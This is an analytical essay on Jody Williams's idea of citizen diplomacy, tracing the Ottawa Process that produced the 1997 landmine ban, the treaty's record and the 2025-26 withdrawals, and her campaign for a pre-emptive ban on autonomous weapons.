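# Jody Williams's theory of citizen diplomacy and its application to autonomous weapons

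## What does Jody Williams mean by citizen diplomacy, and how did it produce the landmine treaty?

Jody Williams, born in 1950 and raised in Vermont, is an American campaigner who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), the coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that she coordinated. She protested against the Vietnam War as a student and later worked for Medical Aid for El Salvador, where she directed a programme that brought children injured in the war to the United States for treatment, according to the Canadian Museum for Human Rights' *Jody Williams and the campaign to ban landmines*. She had spent eleven years trying to change US policy in Central America, with little success, when the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and the German organisation Medico International asked her in November 1991 to coordinate a campaign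 against landmines. She hesitated at first, according to Maclean's *Nobel Peace Prize 1997* (1997). She has since turned to autonomous weapons, or "killer robots", which once activated select and attack targets without further human decision. On her way to talks about them at the Vatican, she complained to Inter Press Service in *We Have Swung into the Dark Ages* (2019) that "nobody is talking about them".

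Williams uses "citizen diplomacy" to mean organised citizens and NGOs working in partnership with governments to make international law. This is more ambitious than the cultural exchange between private individuals that the phrase often describes. The governments are small and middle powers such as Canada, Norway, Austria or Mexico, which lack great military power but can still convene a conference and conclude a treaty. She argues that citizens and these governments can together outlaw a weapon that great powers want to keep.

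Williams set out the idea in her Nobel lecture of December 1997, the text of which appears in RFK Human Rights' *Protection from landmines and non-violence*, and developed it in a 1999 essay for the Nobel Prize's website, *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*. In 2008 she and two campaign colleagues, Stephen Goose and Mary Wareham, published an edited book, *Banning Landmines*. It contains a chapter by Williams and Goose, "Citizen diplomacy and the Ottawa Process: a lasting model?", and another by Williams on human security. The 1999 essay's subtitle, "a model for disarmament initiatives?", is also phrased as a question. The Norwegian Nobel Committee was more confident in its *Press release* of October 1997, which praised the campaign's work with small and medium-sized states as "a convincing example of an effective policy for peace".

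Human security means measuring security by the safety and welfare of people rather than the military strength of states. "Human security, not national security will bring security to everyone in the world," Williams told a Michigan audience in 2009, in a talk covered by Common Dreams' *It's Human Security, Stupid, Not National Security*. This matters to her theory because, if a weapon is judged by what it does to a farmer ten years after the war, surgeons and mine clearers have expertise that a defence ministry lacks, and a claim to take part in decisions about it.

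In the early 1990s, governments negotiated landmine rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN framework treaty of 1980. One of its protocols restricted the use of landmines without banning them. Williams objected in her Nobel lecture that the protocol left commanders to judge in the middle of a battle whether the rules applied. States also decide by consensus under the CCW, so a single objection can stop a proposal. This consensus rule is the main obstacle her model is designed to get around.

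### The causal chain

In rough outline, the model starts with NGOs that have credibility because they work in the field and know the problem first-hand. They form a loose coalition with no central office, so every member has to act. They share information so quickly that governments start coming to them for it, and regular personal contact builds trust between campaigners and officials. Friendly states then identify themselves as a bloc. One of them leaves the usual forum for a new one, where opponents have no veto, and sets a deadline.

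The landmine campaign "came out of the field", as Williams (1997) said in *A Global Ban on Landmines*, her speech at the treaty signing. She named the mine clearers and "the people putting limbs on the victims". The Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Convention and the Nobel Prize* (1998) likewise credits NGOs in heavily mined countries with making mines an international issue. In October 1992 six organisations issued a joint call for a ban: Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. By the end of 1997 the coalition had about 1,000 member organisations in 60 countries.

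The campaigners knew more about the injuries mines caused than about how many mines there were. Maclean's gave an estimate of 100 million buried mines in 1997; a year later, the US State Department's figure was 59 to 69 million. The political scientist Kenneth Rutherford (2000), in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda*, quotes a critic of the ban who thought the campaign had exaggerated the problem but conceded that its pictures of wounded civilians "rapidly galvanized public opinion". Rutherford himself attributes the campaign's effect to NGOs turning a military question into a humanitarian one. Opponents of the ban then had to express sympathy for victims while defending the weapon, and defence ministries were no longer the only authorities on the subject.

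Williams thinks people still misunderstand the coalition's structure. The ICBL had no secretariat or head office, so members had to do the work themselves. They met to agree on strategy and joint action, and then each national campaign did whatever suited its mandate and its country's politics. Members constantly shared news of what they had achieved, and the ICBL often heard of policy changes before governments did.

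Williams writes that the campaign's close cooperation with governments came from travel and face-to-face meetings. Many observers credited e-mail with the campaign's success, a story she calls "something of a mythology". *The Landmine Ban and NGOs*, for instance, examines how the campaign used communications technologies to help achieve the treaty. In the early years, according to Williams, members relied on fax, telephone and post. A fax was still a novelty and seemed to need an immediate answer. Members moved fully to e-mail only well into 1996, after the campaign had spread from mine-producing countries to mine-affected ones, where international faxes and calls cost too much. Even then, they used e-mail mostly to communicate with each other.

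Lemieux (2018), in *The Cascade of Global Norms*, reached a similar conclusion from interviews with participants. She found that the process depended on trust and on "connectors" who could bridge the outlooks of officials and activists. However, all of her interviewees were Canadian members of the winning coalition, and their shared success may have led them to remember more trust than there was.

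### From a failed review to a one-year deadline

The campaign's first platform was the CCW. French activists pressed their government until it asked for a review of the convention in 1993. Delegates from 54 countries negotiated for two and a half years, and in May 1996 they adopted a protocol that tightened restrictions on mines but did not ban them. The review therefore failed by the campaign's standard. That standard is fair, because a ban could not even get on the agenda when Russia, China, India and the United States all wanted to keep the weapon.

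During the review, Williams and her colleagues began inviting pro-ban delegates to lunch. Nine governments came to the first lunch in January 1996, 13 to the second in April and 17 to the last. The campaigners also gave the press a "good guy" list of friendly states. Williams recalls that the first meetings felt tentative, and that some NGOs feared governments would take over the process to undermine a ban. At the final meeting, the Canadians offered to host a conference of like-minded states that autumn.

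Canada had only recently come to support a ban. One of its officials told Maclean's that his predecessor had handed him the landmine file with the words "Here's a real loser." At the time, the defence department set the policy, and it considered mines indispensable. The official attributed the change largely to Mines Action Canada, the national coalition of NGOs, which "kept poking at our arguments" until civil servants began to doubt them.

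Fifty governments came to Ottawa as full participants from 3 to 5 October 1996, with 24 more observing. They agreed on a declaration of intent and a plan of action. In his closing remarks, Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, challenged everyone to return within about a year to sign a treaty. The campaigners cheered. "The silence of the governments in the room was deafening," Williams said in her Nobel lecture, and even the states that truly wanted a ban were horrified. But they had just endorsed a declaration in favour of one. Until then, their position had required no action. Axworthy's deadline meant each government had to honour it or drop it, and often had to choose between its foreign ministry and its generals. This negotiation outside the usual UN forums became known as the Ottawa Process.

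Austria wrote the treaty text, circulating three drafts in about six months, and governments worked on it at meetings in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels. Meanwhile the bloc grew. South Africa, a major producer of mines, banned them in February 1997, and other African states then joined the process. Britain joined after Labour won the election in May.

### Oslo, September 1997

Ninety states took part in the final negotiations in Oslo and 32 observed, according to *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997). The rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, but nobody ever called a vote. The South African chairman, Jacob Selebi, judged what most delegations supported and proceeded on that basis, which he could do because everyone knew how a vote would go.

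The United States announced only on 18 August that it would take part, and it arrived with five linked demands, which Rutherford describes as a take-it-or-leave-it package. The demands compare with the text the conference adopted as follows.

| US demand | Adopted text |
|---|---|
| An exception for mines in Korea | No exceptions by place; states undertake "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon |
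| A long delay before the treaty took effect | Entry into force about six months after the 40th ratification; four years to destroy stockpiles, ten to clear mined land |
| A narrower definition, to protect anti-tank systems that include antipersonnel mines | A ban on all mines that the presence or contact of a person sets off; anti-handling devices on anti-tank mines stay legal |
| Stricter verification | Annual self-reporting, with fact-finding missions if a majority of states agrees |
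| A right to withdraw in a national emergency | Withdrawal on six months' notice, but with no effect during an armed conflict in which the state is engaged |

Australia, Germany and Spain would have accepted some of the US demands, but the African states would not. They made up about a third of the participants, enough to keep any concession to Washington from reaching two-thirds, and several, such as Angola and Mozambique, were among the most heavily mined countries in the world. Delegates also saw little to gain from a compromise, since Russia and China were not going to sign an unambiguous ban whatever the Americans got. On the definition, the US argued that an antipersonnel mine placed near an anti-tank mine should count as an anti-handling device, which one negotiator compared to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". In a late-night call, the Canadian prime minister and President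 Clinton discussed dropping every demand except the delay, which the ICBL denounced. The US would have lost a vote, and it withdrew on the last working day.

At a press conference recorded in the United Nations' *In progress at UNHQ* (1997), Williams dismissed Korea as a pretext and said Washington really wanted "to keep its smart mines", meaning mines that destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. Her claim has some support. Disarmament Diplomacy's *The Campaign to Ban Landmines* (1997) records that the American objections covered the loss of anti-tank systems as well as the Korean border, and that Senator Jesse Helms defended the refusal to sign on the ground that "smart" mines were vital.

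Williams's claim that Oslo produced, perhaps for the first time, a treaty stronger than the draft on the table needs qualifying. Human Rights Watch (2011) recalled that campaigners had feared "death by a 1000 tiny cuts" and were surprised when the text improved over the three weeks. But Velin's notes show that some provisions were weakened. The time limit for destroying stockpiles went from a proposed three years to four. States may keep mines for training, and the treaty doesn't specify how many. The preamble describes states only as "wishing to do their utmost" for victims, although a later article obliges those able to help to do so. Williams listed the training exemption and the anti-handling devices among the campaign's regrets. The core of the ban survived with no exceptions for any country, which would not have happened under consensus.

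States signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997. At the ceremony, Williams spoke of 125 governments prepared to sign, but in her Nobel lecture a week later and in her 1999 essay she put the number at 121. The Cambodian Mine Action Centre, in *Anti-Personnel Landmines*, and Lemieux both give 122, which is the better-supported figure. The campaigners had expected far fewer. When a handful of them bet on the number over dinner a year earlier, Williams guessed 36.

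### Method or timing?

Williams attributes the treaty only partly to citizen diplomacy. The first cause she gives in her 1999 essay is the end of the Cold War. With less fear of nuclear war, people looked at how wars had been fought and which weapons had hurt civilians most, and governments no longer had to side with one of the two superpowers. Diplomats also had time to spare. A Canadian official central to the negotiations told Rutherford that the arms control agenda was bare. Elections the campaign could not have arranged also helped. The Canadian government elected in 1993 opened foreign policy to NGOs, the South African government elected in 1994 included many old allies of the campaigners, and the British Labour Party came to power with a ban already in its programme.

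Another explanation comes from neorealism, the school of international relations that explains treaties by the interests of states. On this view, mines don't win wars, so states lost little by giving them up, and those that signed were the ones that didn't need them. Rutherford's regional figures are consistent with this. In the Middle East 71 per cent of states opposed the treaty, against fewer than 7 per cent in the Americas, where borders were more peaceful. Rutherford replies that neorealism can explain who signed but not how the issue reached the agenda, since every state still regarded mines as legal as late as 1994. That seems right, but it concedes a good deal, because NGOs may be able to force governments to consider a ban and still win agreement mainly from those that give up little by signing.

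The best evidence for the method is a comparison between the Ottawa Process and the consensus forums of the 1990s. Both operated after the Cold War, but the Ottawa Process produced a treaty in 14 months, while the CCW review ended without a ban and the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing body for negotiating arms treaties, could not agree in 1997 even to discuss mines. Ariane Sand-Trigo of the International Committee of the Red Cross attributed the speed to taking the issue "out of the context of negotiations by consensus", and Williams gave the same reason among others.

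The comparison is imperfect. Mexico, which supported the ban, used its veto to block landmine talks at the Conference on Disarmament, where a ban might have failed. Velin had heard from sources close to Canada that deadlock there suited the Canadian government until its own treaty was ready. China, Russia and India did not negotiate in Oslo, so the new rules produced a strict text but did not change the Chinese or Russian position.

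The end of the Cold War made a treaty possible, and the deadline and the loss of the veto explain why it came so fast and with so few exceptions. It is harder to test whether a loose structure and personal trust were also necessary, because the evidence is largely what participants have said since. Even the survey behind one official list of lessons drew fewer than 40 responses from Africa, the most heavily mined continent, according to *The Ottawa Process*, an article on those lessons.

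### Whom do the NGOs represent?

At the signing, Williams told the delegates that governments and civil society were now together "a super power". In *The Ottawa Convention Banning Landmines* (*European Journal of International Law*, 2000), the law professor Kenneth Anderson found this sort of talk alarming. Many lawyers and activists had praised the treaty as a democratisation of international law, made "from below". Anderson denies that there is an international civil society in any democratic sense, since nobody elects NGOs or can vote them out. In his view, the process strengthened a transnational elite at the expense of democracy, which he thinks can only be local. Beier, a scholar at McMaster University, has a related doubt. The claim that the ICBL expresses global civil society implies a broad franchise, which the campaign may not have had.

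The obvious objection is that NGOs did not sign the treaty. Governments chose the negotiators, adopted the text and ratified it, and many of them answered to voters. The public seems to have agreed with them. Rutherford cites a 1996 Gallup poll of 21 countries in which support for joining a ban ranged from 58 per cent in Japan to 92 per cent in Denmark. Support was 60 per cent in the United States, but its elected president refused to sign.

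This reply is a better defense of the treaty than of the rhetoric. Sudan, Qatar and Turkmenistan also took part in the Oslo negotiations, and their governments could hardly give the treaty a democratic mandate. Anderson could also point out that at least four countries (Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands) had an NGO representative among their diplomats. Some of these representatives negotiated the article on aid to victims and mine clearance on their government's behalf, but the official list of delegates did not identify them as coming from NGOs. A government is entitled to appoint whom it likes, but a Dutch or Canadian voter reading that list could not have told which delegates had come from the campaign.

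Anderson's picture fits least well at the moment that decided the outcome. The American demands failed because African governments, with mines in their own soil or their neighbours', held the third of the votes needed to block them. Campaigners had worked hard to bring those governments to Oslo, but the votes belonged to states.

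## Do treaties made without the great powers work, and do they last?

Russia, China, India and the United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, so it does not legally bind them. Its supporters hoped to change their behaviour anyway. In *Norms without the great powers* (2015), Adam Bower, a scholar of international relations, uses the landmine ban to explain how that could happen. In his account, a new treaty creates a community of states with its own standard of conduct within the wider society of all states. Governments outside the treaty still care about their standing in that wider society. Once most other states treat a weapon as illegitimate, these governments have to justify each use of it and may eventually decide that it is not worth the trouble.

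This stigma also works through trade and alliances. Members must stop making and transferring mines, so manufacturers lose customers and the remaining buyers have fewer suppliers. Members also promise not to help anyone else use mines, so an American commander who wanted to lay a minefield during a NATO operation would have to plan around British and Canadian units that could not take part.

Among countries outside the treaty, the United States should be the most responsive to such pressure, and for a long time it behaved much like a member. It hardly used antipersonnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War. This record is consistent with Bower's argument but doesn't prove it, because the United States stopped exporting the mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed, and its later wars in Iraq and Afghanistan gave it little reason to lay defensive minefields.

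### What members and outsiders did

The treaty's clearest effect is the destruction of stockpiles. According to Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the ICBL's own research arm, 94 members have destroyed more than 55 million mines between them. Only Greece and Ukraine still hold stocks after missing their four-year deadlines. Many of these governments probably no longer needed the mines, but storing them costs little, and it is hard to see why so many governments would have paid to destroy theirs on a schedule without the treaty. The training exemption that campaigners regretted in 1997 has spared relatively few mines. Sixty-two members keep some under it, and Bangladesh and Finland each hold more than 12,000.

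Production shrank too. More than 50 states once made antipersonnel mines. Landmine Monitor listed 12 producers in 2025, all outside the treaty. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively making or developing mines. The other eight (China, Pakistan, Iran, Vietnam, Singapore, North Korea, Cuba and Armenia) are listed because they have not ruled out future production. Their inactivity fits a shrinking market, though a state with enough mines stockpiled also has no need to produce more.

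The ban has had much less effect on governments at war. The 2026 edition of the Monitor found new mine use by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Armed groups also laid mines in a dozen countries, from Colombia to Togo. Most of those countries belong to the treaty, but armed groups cannot join it and have no seat at its meetings. Bower's mechanism depends on governments caring about their standing, and the governments of Myanmar and Russia have shown little sign that they do.

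### Why casualties are rising

Mines and other unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10 per cent more than the year before and the most since 2020, according to the Mines Advisory Group's summary, *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports deaths and injuries separately.

| Recorded casualties | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
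| Total | 6,279 | 6,929 |
| Killed | 1,945 | 1,955 |
| Injured | 4,325 | 4,930 |
| In Myanmar | 2,029 | 1,891 |
| In Syria | 1,015 | 1,602 |
| Civilian share | 90% | 84% |

Syria accounts for 587 of the 650 additional casualties in 2025. Large numbers of civilians returned home after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024, and many of them set off mines and shells that were already there. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes the 2025 total partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines, which may be right but doesn't explain the increase. The European withdrawals from the treaty cannot have contributed to it, since the earliest took effect four days before the end of 2025.

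Over the longer record, too, the yearly casualty total mostly rises and falls with wars. Earlier editions of the Monitor counted about 3,500 casualties in 2013, the lowest figure since the Monitor began, and more than 8,500 in 2016, amid heavy fighting in Afghanistan, Libya, Ukraine and Yemen. Treaty membership barely changed between those years. The total also includes casualties from shells and bombs that the treaty does not cover.

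A better measure of the treaty is the number of casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines. Landmine Monitor recorded 1,540 in 2024, three times as many as in 2020 and the most since 2011. Improvised mines caused 2,077 more. According to Arab News' *Landmine casualties swell amid ban challenges*, the rise in overall casualties that year came largely from Myanmar, Syria and Russia, which are outside the treaty, and from Ukraine, which belongs to it.

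Clearance saves lives whoever pays for it, which makes the treaty's own contribution harder to isolate. Deminers cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025 and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). Worldwide spending on mine action was $1.07 billion in 2024. Some of this spending results from the treaty, which obliges members to help one another if they can. But the United States, which has no such obligation, was one of the three largest donors, alongside Germany and the European Union. Donors also favour countries in the news. Ukraine received a third of all international funding in 2024, while Chad, Guinea-Bissau, Mauritania and Niger got little or nothing.

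The duty to clear mined land within ten years has proved the hardest to meet. Of the 32 members that still have a deadline, 26 have been working towards it for 20 years or more, and only five countries have finished since 2014.

### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

Campaigners and friendly governments have repeated the method twice, first against cluster munitions, which are bombs or shells that scatter many smaller bomblets. Some bomblets fail to explode and then act much like landmines. When the CCW could not agree in 2006 to negotiate a ban, Norway invited willing states to Oslo, and 107 governments adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Matthew Bolton and Thomas Nash studied these negotiations in a 2010 article in *Global Policy*. They concluded, much as Williams does, that middle powers and NGOs can make global policy over the objections of larger states because each supplies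 what the other lacks. Nash had coordinated the NGO coalition, so the article is partly a participant's account of a success.

The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out of the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The treaty worked among its members, which had destroyed all their declared stocks by the end of 2023. It also had some effect on outsiders. When Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making cluster munitions in 2016, it cited the political climate as well as falling orders, which is unusually direct evidence of stigma.

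The Convention on Cluster Munitions did not stop Russia and Ukraine, neither of which had joined it, from using the weapons after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The United States began sending them to Ukraine in 2023. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the treaty. MAG noted in December 2026 that the latest monitoring report on cluster munitions had found that casualties had risen by almost 240 per cent.

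The 2017 nuclear ban treaty went further by prohibiting a weapon on which the great powers base their security. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons worked with Austria, Mexico, South Africa and other governments, and 122 states voted for the text at the United Nations. The nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, as did every NATO member except the Netherlands, which voted against. More than 70 countries have since joined, but none of the nine has given up a warhead because of the treaty. Even the effect on their allies has been modest. Germany and Norway sent observers to the members' first two meetings, in 2022 and 2023, but not to the third in 2025.

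The method has produced a treaty each time, but its influence on states that stayed out has weakened as the weapon has mattered more to them. Landmines and cluster munitions were useful but replaceable for most armies. The governments that own nuclear weapons regard them as essential.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

No state left the Mine Ban Treaty in its first 26 years in force. Then five left within two months: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on 27 December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Before they left, every EU member and 97 per cent of NATO members belonged to the treaty, according to a press conference on 1 December 2025 hosted by UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute. The withdrawals cut both shares to about 81 per cent. Worldwide, membership fell from 166 to 161, then rose to 162 when Lebanon joined.

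The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states had explained in March 2025 that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed the freedom to choose any weapon that could help defend the alliance's eastern flank. They promised to keep respecting humanitarian law and protecting civilians. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, has called Russia a long-term threat to Finnish and European security. Russia has no obligation to give up mines and has used them extensively in Ukraine. A country as small as Estonia can give up little territory while it waits for reinforcements.

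Two of the five are already rearming. Finland intends to buy a million mines for about €100 million (The Moscow Times, *Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин*, 2026) and is moving to restart domestic production (Newdick, *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*, 2026). Poland also plans to manufacture mines, and the two countries' plans together run to millions (Euronews, *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots*, 2026). Critics such as Overton warn of civilian casualties and weaker humanitarian protections (*Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, 2026). The plans also weaken the argument from a shrinking market, since both countries would be new producers inside the European Union.

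Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing country is at war. In 2025 it instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, arguing that Russia, which had never joined, had an unfair advantage. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and Landmine Monitor calls the attempt unlawful. Ukraine's predicament is real, but if a member can suspend the ban because it is under attack, the ban applies only in peacetime.

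The United States encouraged this by announcing two transfers of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024, which seemed to end its own export moratorium of 1992. On Bower's account, pressure from allies should draw an outsider towards the treaty, but here an outsider supplied a member with the banned weapon. In 2020 President Trump cancelled an Obama policy that confined American use of the mines to the Korean peninsula. President Biden adopted a similar policy in 2022, and the Pentagon revoked it in December 2025. American restraint has therefore depended on who was president, which suggests that stigma works mainly on governments already inclined to heed it.

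The exits fit the neorealist view that states keep such promises while they give up little by doing so, but that view does not explain every state that stayed. Norway, which also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, has remained in the treaty. Lebanon joined despite repeated wars along its southern border.

### Williams's reply

Williams and the ICBL responded to the five governments with a joint statement, released on 17 June 2025 with the signatures of 100 Nobel laureates. The signatories urged the five to reconsider. They also criticised Russia and the United States for undermining the ban, and the Trump administration for suspending money for mine clearance. Nobel Women's Initiative's *Nobel Laureates Back the Ban on Antipersonnel Landmines* (2025) lists Lech Walesa, the former president of Poland, and the Ukrainian human rights lawyer Oleksandra Matviichuk among the signatories. The Baltic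 parliaments had already voted to leave, and the statement did not change any government's position.

"Landmines do not stop an invasion or influence the outcome of a war," Williams said when the statement came out. She added that they were far more likely to hurt civilians than soldiers.

The war in Ukraine contradicts the second half of her military claim. In the summer of 2023, Ukrainian brigades attacking in the south ran into Russian minefields hundreds of metres deep. They lost armoured vehicles and had to send engineers ahead on foot to clear lanes under artillery fire. That November, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, wrote in *The Economist* that breaching minefields was among the main problems his forces had to solve to escape a stalemate. Mines influenced the course of the war, though they were not the only reason the offensive failed.

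It is less clear how much of this was due to the banned weapon. The Russian minefields combined antipersonnel mines with anti-tank mines, which every treaty member may still use. The antipersonnel mines made the anti-tank mines harder to remove, but it is difficult to estimate how much they added to the delay. Williams's argument about invasions is stronger, because Ukraine still had a large stock of antipersonnel mines in February 2022 and Russia invaded anyway. However, the five governments wanted mines as one part of a defence, to slow an attacker, and did not claim that mines alone would stop one.

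Williams's claim that antipersonnel mines had no military value also creates a problem for her theory. If she is right, the states that gave up the mines in 1997 sacrificed nothing, and the treaty is poor evidence that citizens and small states can overcome military interests. The treaty would be stronger evidence if the mines had some military value and states gave them up over their generals' objections.

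Williams's point about civilians is much better supported. Civilians made up 84 per cent of recorded casualties in 2025, and half of the victims were children. The true civilian share is probably lower, because armies at war rarely publish their losses. But the harm also lasts long after any military benefit has gone. Syria had 1,602 casualties, and Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, a co-author of the 2026 Monitor, called it "a post-war crisis" in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

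## How did Williams apply the model to killer robots?

Williams wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons before armies had them, whereas landmines had injured people for decades before anyone campaigned to ban them. She came to the subject through drones. Her *Borderless Battlefield* (2011) mainly attacks the CIA's drone strikes, above all in Pakistan, where there were 118 in 2010 according to press reports. She argued that killing suspects far from any battlefield is illegal, and that a secret target list left nobody accountable for mistakes.

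Williams turned to fully autonomous weapons only in the closing pages. An ethicist at the US Naval Academy had told Congress that unmanned weapons required better-informed and better-monitored decision makers. Williams thought this would not be enough once no person operated the weapon, and called for an outright ban. She also worried about who was making policy. The Pentagon's annual drone budget had grown from $1.7 billion to $4.5 billion in four years, and she believed that companies seeking that money were pushing the military towards autonomy without any public debate.

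Williams recalled in *The Inevitabilities of Killer Robots* (VICE, 2015) that nine NGOs met in New York in October 2012 and agreed to start a campaign. The following month, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a pre-emptive treaty. Williams discussed the report the next day in *Killer Robots* (Democracy Now!, 2012) with Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch, her co-editor on *Banning Landmines*. She said they envisioned "a very similar campaign" to the one against landmines, again with partner governments. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, began in London in April 2013.

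Williams had run the ICBL. She co-founded this campaign too, but Mary Wareham, the third editor of *Banning Landmines*, coordinated it from Human Rights Watch. Williams was a spokesperson, addressing diplomats in Geneva and reporters in national capitals. She also chaired the Nobel Women's Initiative, a group of women peace laureates that joined the coalition. More than 20 Nobel peace laureates soon supported the ban, according to the Initiative's *Meet Jody Williams, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*. Williams was well placed to recruit them, but there is little on record about who approached whom.

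### What she kept and what was new

In an April 2015 Democracy Now! interview, *Nobel Peace Prize Laureate Launches Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, Williams said the landmine coalition had needed governments as partners because protesters can't write a treaty. The new campaign also began with a broad coalition. It had 54 member organisations in its early years and more than 270 by October 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

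The campaign also began with one simple demand, a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The demand left out drones, although Williams had spent most of her 2011 article attacking their use. She explained that a drone may fly itself for thousands of miles, but a person still decides to fire. This distinction kept the demand short and spared the campaign a fight over a weapon that, by her count, 40 countries already had.

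She also pressed governments by name. In March 2019 she urged Germany to lead the movement for a ban, telling reporters in Berlin, "You cannot lead from the rear," according to Reuters' *Germany urged to champion global treaty to ban killer robots* (2019). As with Canada in 1996, she wanted a respectable middle power to take responsibility for the treaty.

The biggest difference from the landmine campaign was that the new campaign had no victims. Landmine NGOs had drawn their authority from fitting artificial limbs and clearing fields, and no one had yet done comparable work for people injured by autonomous weapons. Scientists supplied much of the missing authority. The AI researcher Stuart Russell recalls in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology) that Human Rights Watch e-mailed him in February 2013 to ask for his support. Sauer (2016) recounts in *Stopping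 'Killer Robots'* that more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter in 2015 warning of an arms race.

The campaign needed these experts because its case depended on a forecast. In 2012 Goose said most roboticists expected the weapons in ten to thirty years. By 2019 Williams and her colleagues were warning that armies could deploy them in three or four years. Such forecasts are worth acting on because, as *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law* (2021) observes, the use of a technology becomes much harder to influence once it is cheap and widespread. The article also notes that governments have rarely managed to regulate a technology before then.

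### Her case against the weapons

Williams made her fullest case in *Killer Robots: A Third Revolution in Warfare?*, which the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs published in two parts, on 19 and 26 March 2021. The title refers to autonomous weapons as a possible third revolution, after gunpowder and nuclear weapons.

Her first objection is that a machine that kills a person violates human dignity, because it has no empathy or compassion. Her second is that machines would struggle to follow the laws of war, which require soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh the military advantage of an attack against the harm to civilians, often in unforeseen circumstances. In a clip included in Truthout's *Killer Robots*, a transcript of the 2012 interview, Tom Standage of *The Economist* suggested that robot soldiers could be better than human ones, because they would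 not act in anger and could be programmed not to rape or burn villages. Williams replied that they would not show mercy either. Neither argument settles whether robots or human soldiers would kill more civilians, and the answer could change as the technology improves. The dignity objection would still apply even if the machines obeyed the law perfectly.

She also fears escalation. If two powers sent swarms of autonomous jets against each other, neither would know how the other's jets were programmed, and hackers might interfere with both swarms. Nobody could predict the result, and she thinks the fighting might even escalate to nuclear weapons.

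Her other arguments concern who controls the use of force. After an unlawful killing, a court might have to choose between the manufacturer, the programmer and the commander who launched the weapon. The commander is the obvious candidate, having decided to use it, but would be hard to convict of a war crime that no one intended or could have predicted. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor who opposes a total ban, agrees that existing criminal law might leave nobody accountable.

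Williams argues that the weapons would be biased because people, not a neutral "superior intellect," would program them and build in their own prejudices, as has already happened with facial recognition. This is hard to reconcile with her claim that machines would make the decisions. If programmers' assumptions determine who dies, people are still deciding, only earlier and out of sight. That is arguably a stronger objection, because programmers, unlike a soldier at a checkpoint, would not have seen the person being shot.

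Williams thinks autonomous weapons would make it easier to go to war, because a government would not have to worry about its own dead soldiers upsetting the public. But long-range missiles and ordinary drones also spare a government its own casualties, and the campaign does not propose to ban those. The loss of witnesses is more specific to autonomy, since a fully autonomous drone would have no pilot to speak publicly about its strikes. Some drone pilots have spoken about their distress, including one who discovered after leaving the programme that he had taken part in strikes that killed 1,626 people.

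Finally, Williams expects the weapons to reach police forces and border guards, who could use them against protesters. In 2015 she pointed to North Dakota, which had just allowed its police to arm drones with tasers, tear gas and rubber bullets. A ban under the CCW would not address this danger, since the convention covers armed conflict and not ordinary policing. Banning police use would require a treaty with a wider scope, like that of the Mine Ban Treaty.

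### "Inevitable" and "premature"

Williams also objects when supporters of the weapons call them "inevitable". In *Killer robots are not "inevitable"* (2015), which she published during a CCW meeting in Geneva that April, she calls the word "disempowering" because people who believe that nothing can stop a weapon don't try to stop it, and their inaction helps to bring it about. In her VICE essay she added that no army needed the weapons while none had them, but once one army did, others would say they needed them too.

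The best reply relies on rivalry between states, without claiming that technology is unstoppable. Each government might prefer a world without autonomous weapons and still build them, because it can't trust the others. Williams herself quoted a version of this argument in 2011, from a defence contractor who had written that the United States had "little choice" but to pursue military robots, because the first country to have them would gain enormous advantages. Christopher Ford, then a State Department official, wrote in a 2020 paper on his website, New Paradigms Forum, that China saw military AI as the key to transforming its power relative to the United States. Jason Sibert, who runs a peace organisation and shares many of Williams's aims, complained in *Learning From Jody Williams* (2021) that she never discusses these tensions. That is too strong, given what she has written about rival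 swarms, but she says little about how to overcome these tensions.

A treaty could stop an arms race in autonomous weapons if the rivals joined it and could check that the others were complying, but Williams's model is designed to produce treaties without the rivals' participation. That was less of a problem with landmines, which most countries could give up regardless of what the United States or China did. The United States is unlikely to give up autonomous weapons just because a smaller country such as Austria does. Williams is right that calling the weapons inevitable discourages opposition, but she has not shown how a treaty among small and middle powers would end a race between large ones.

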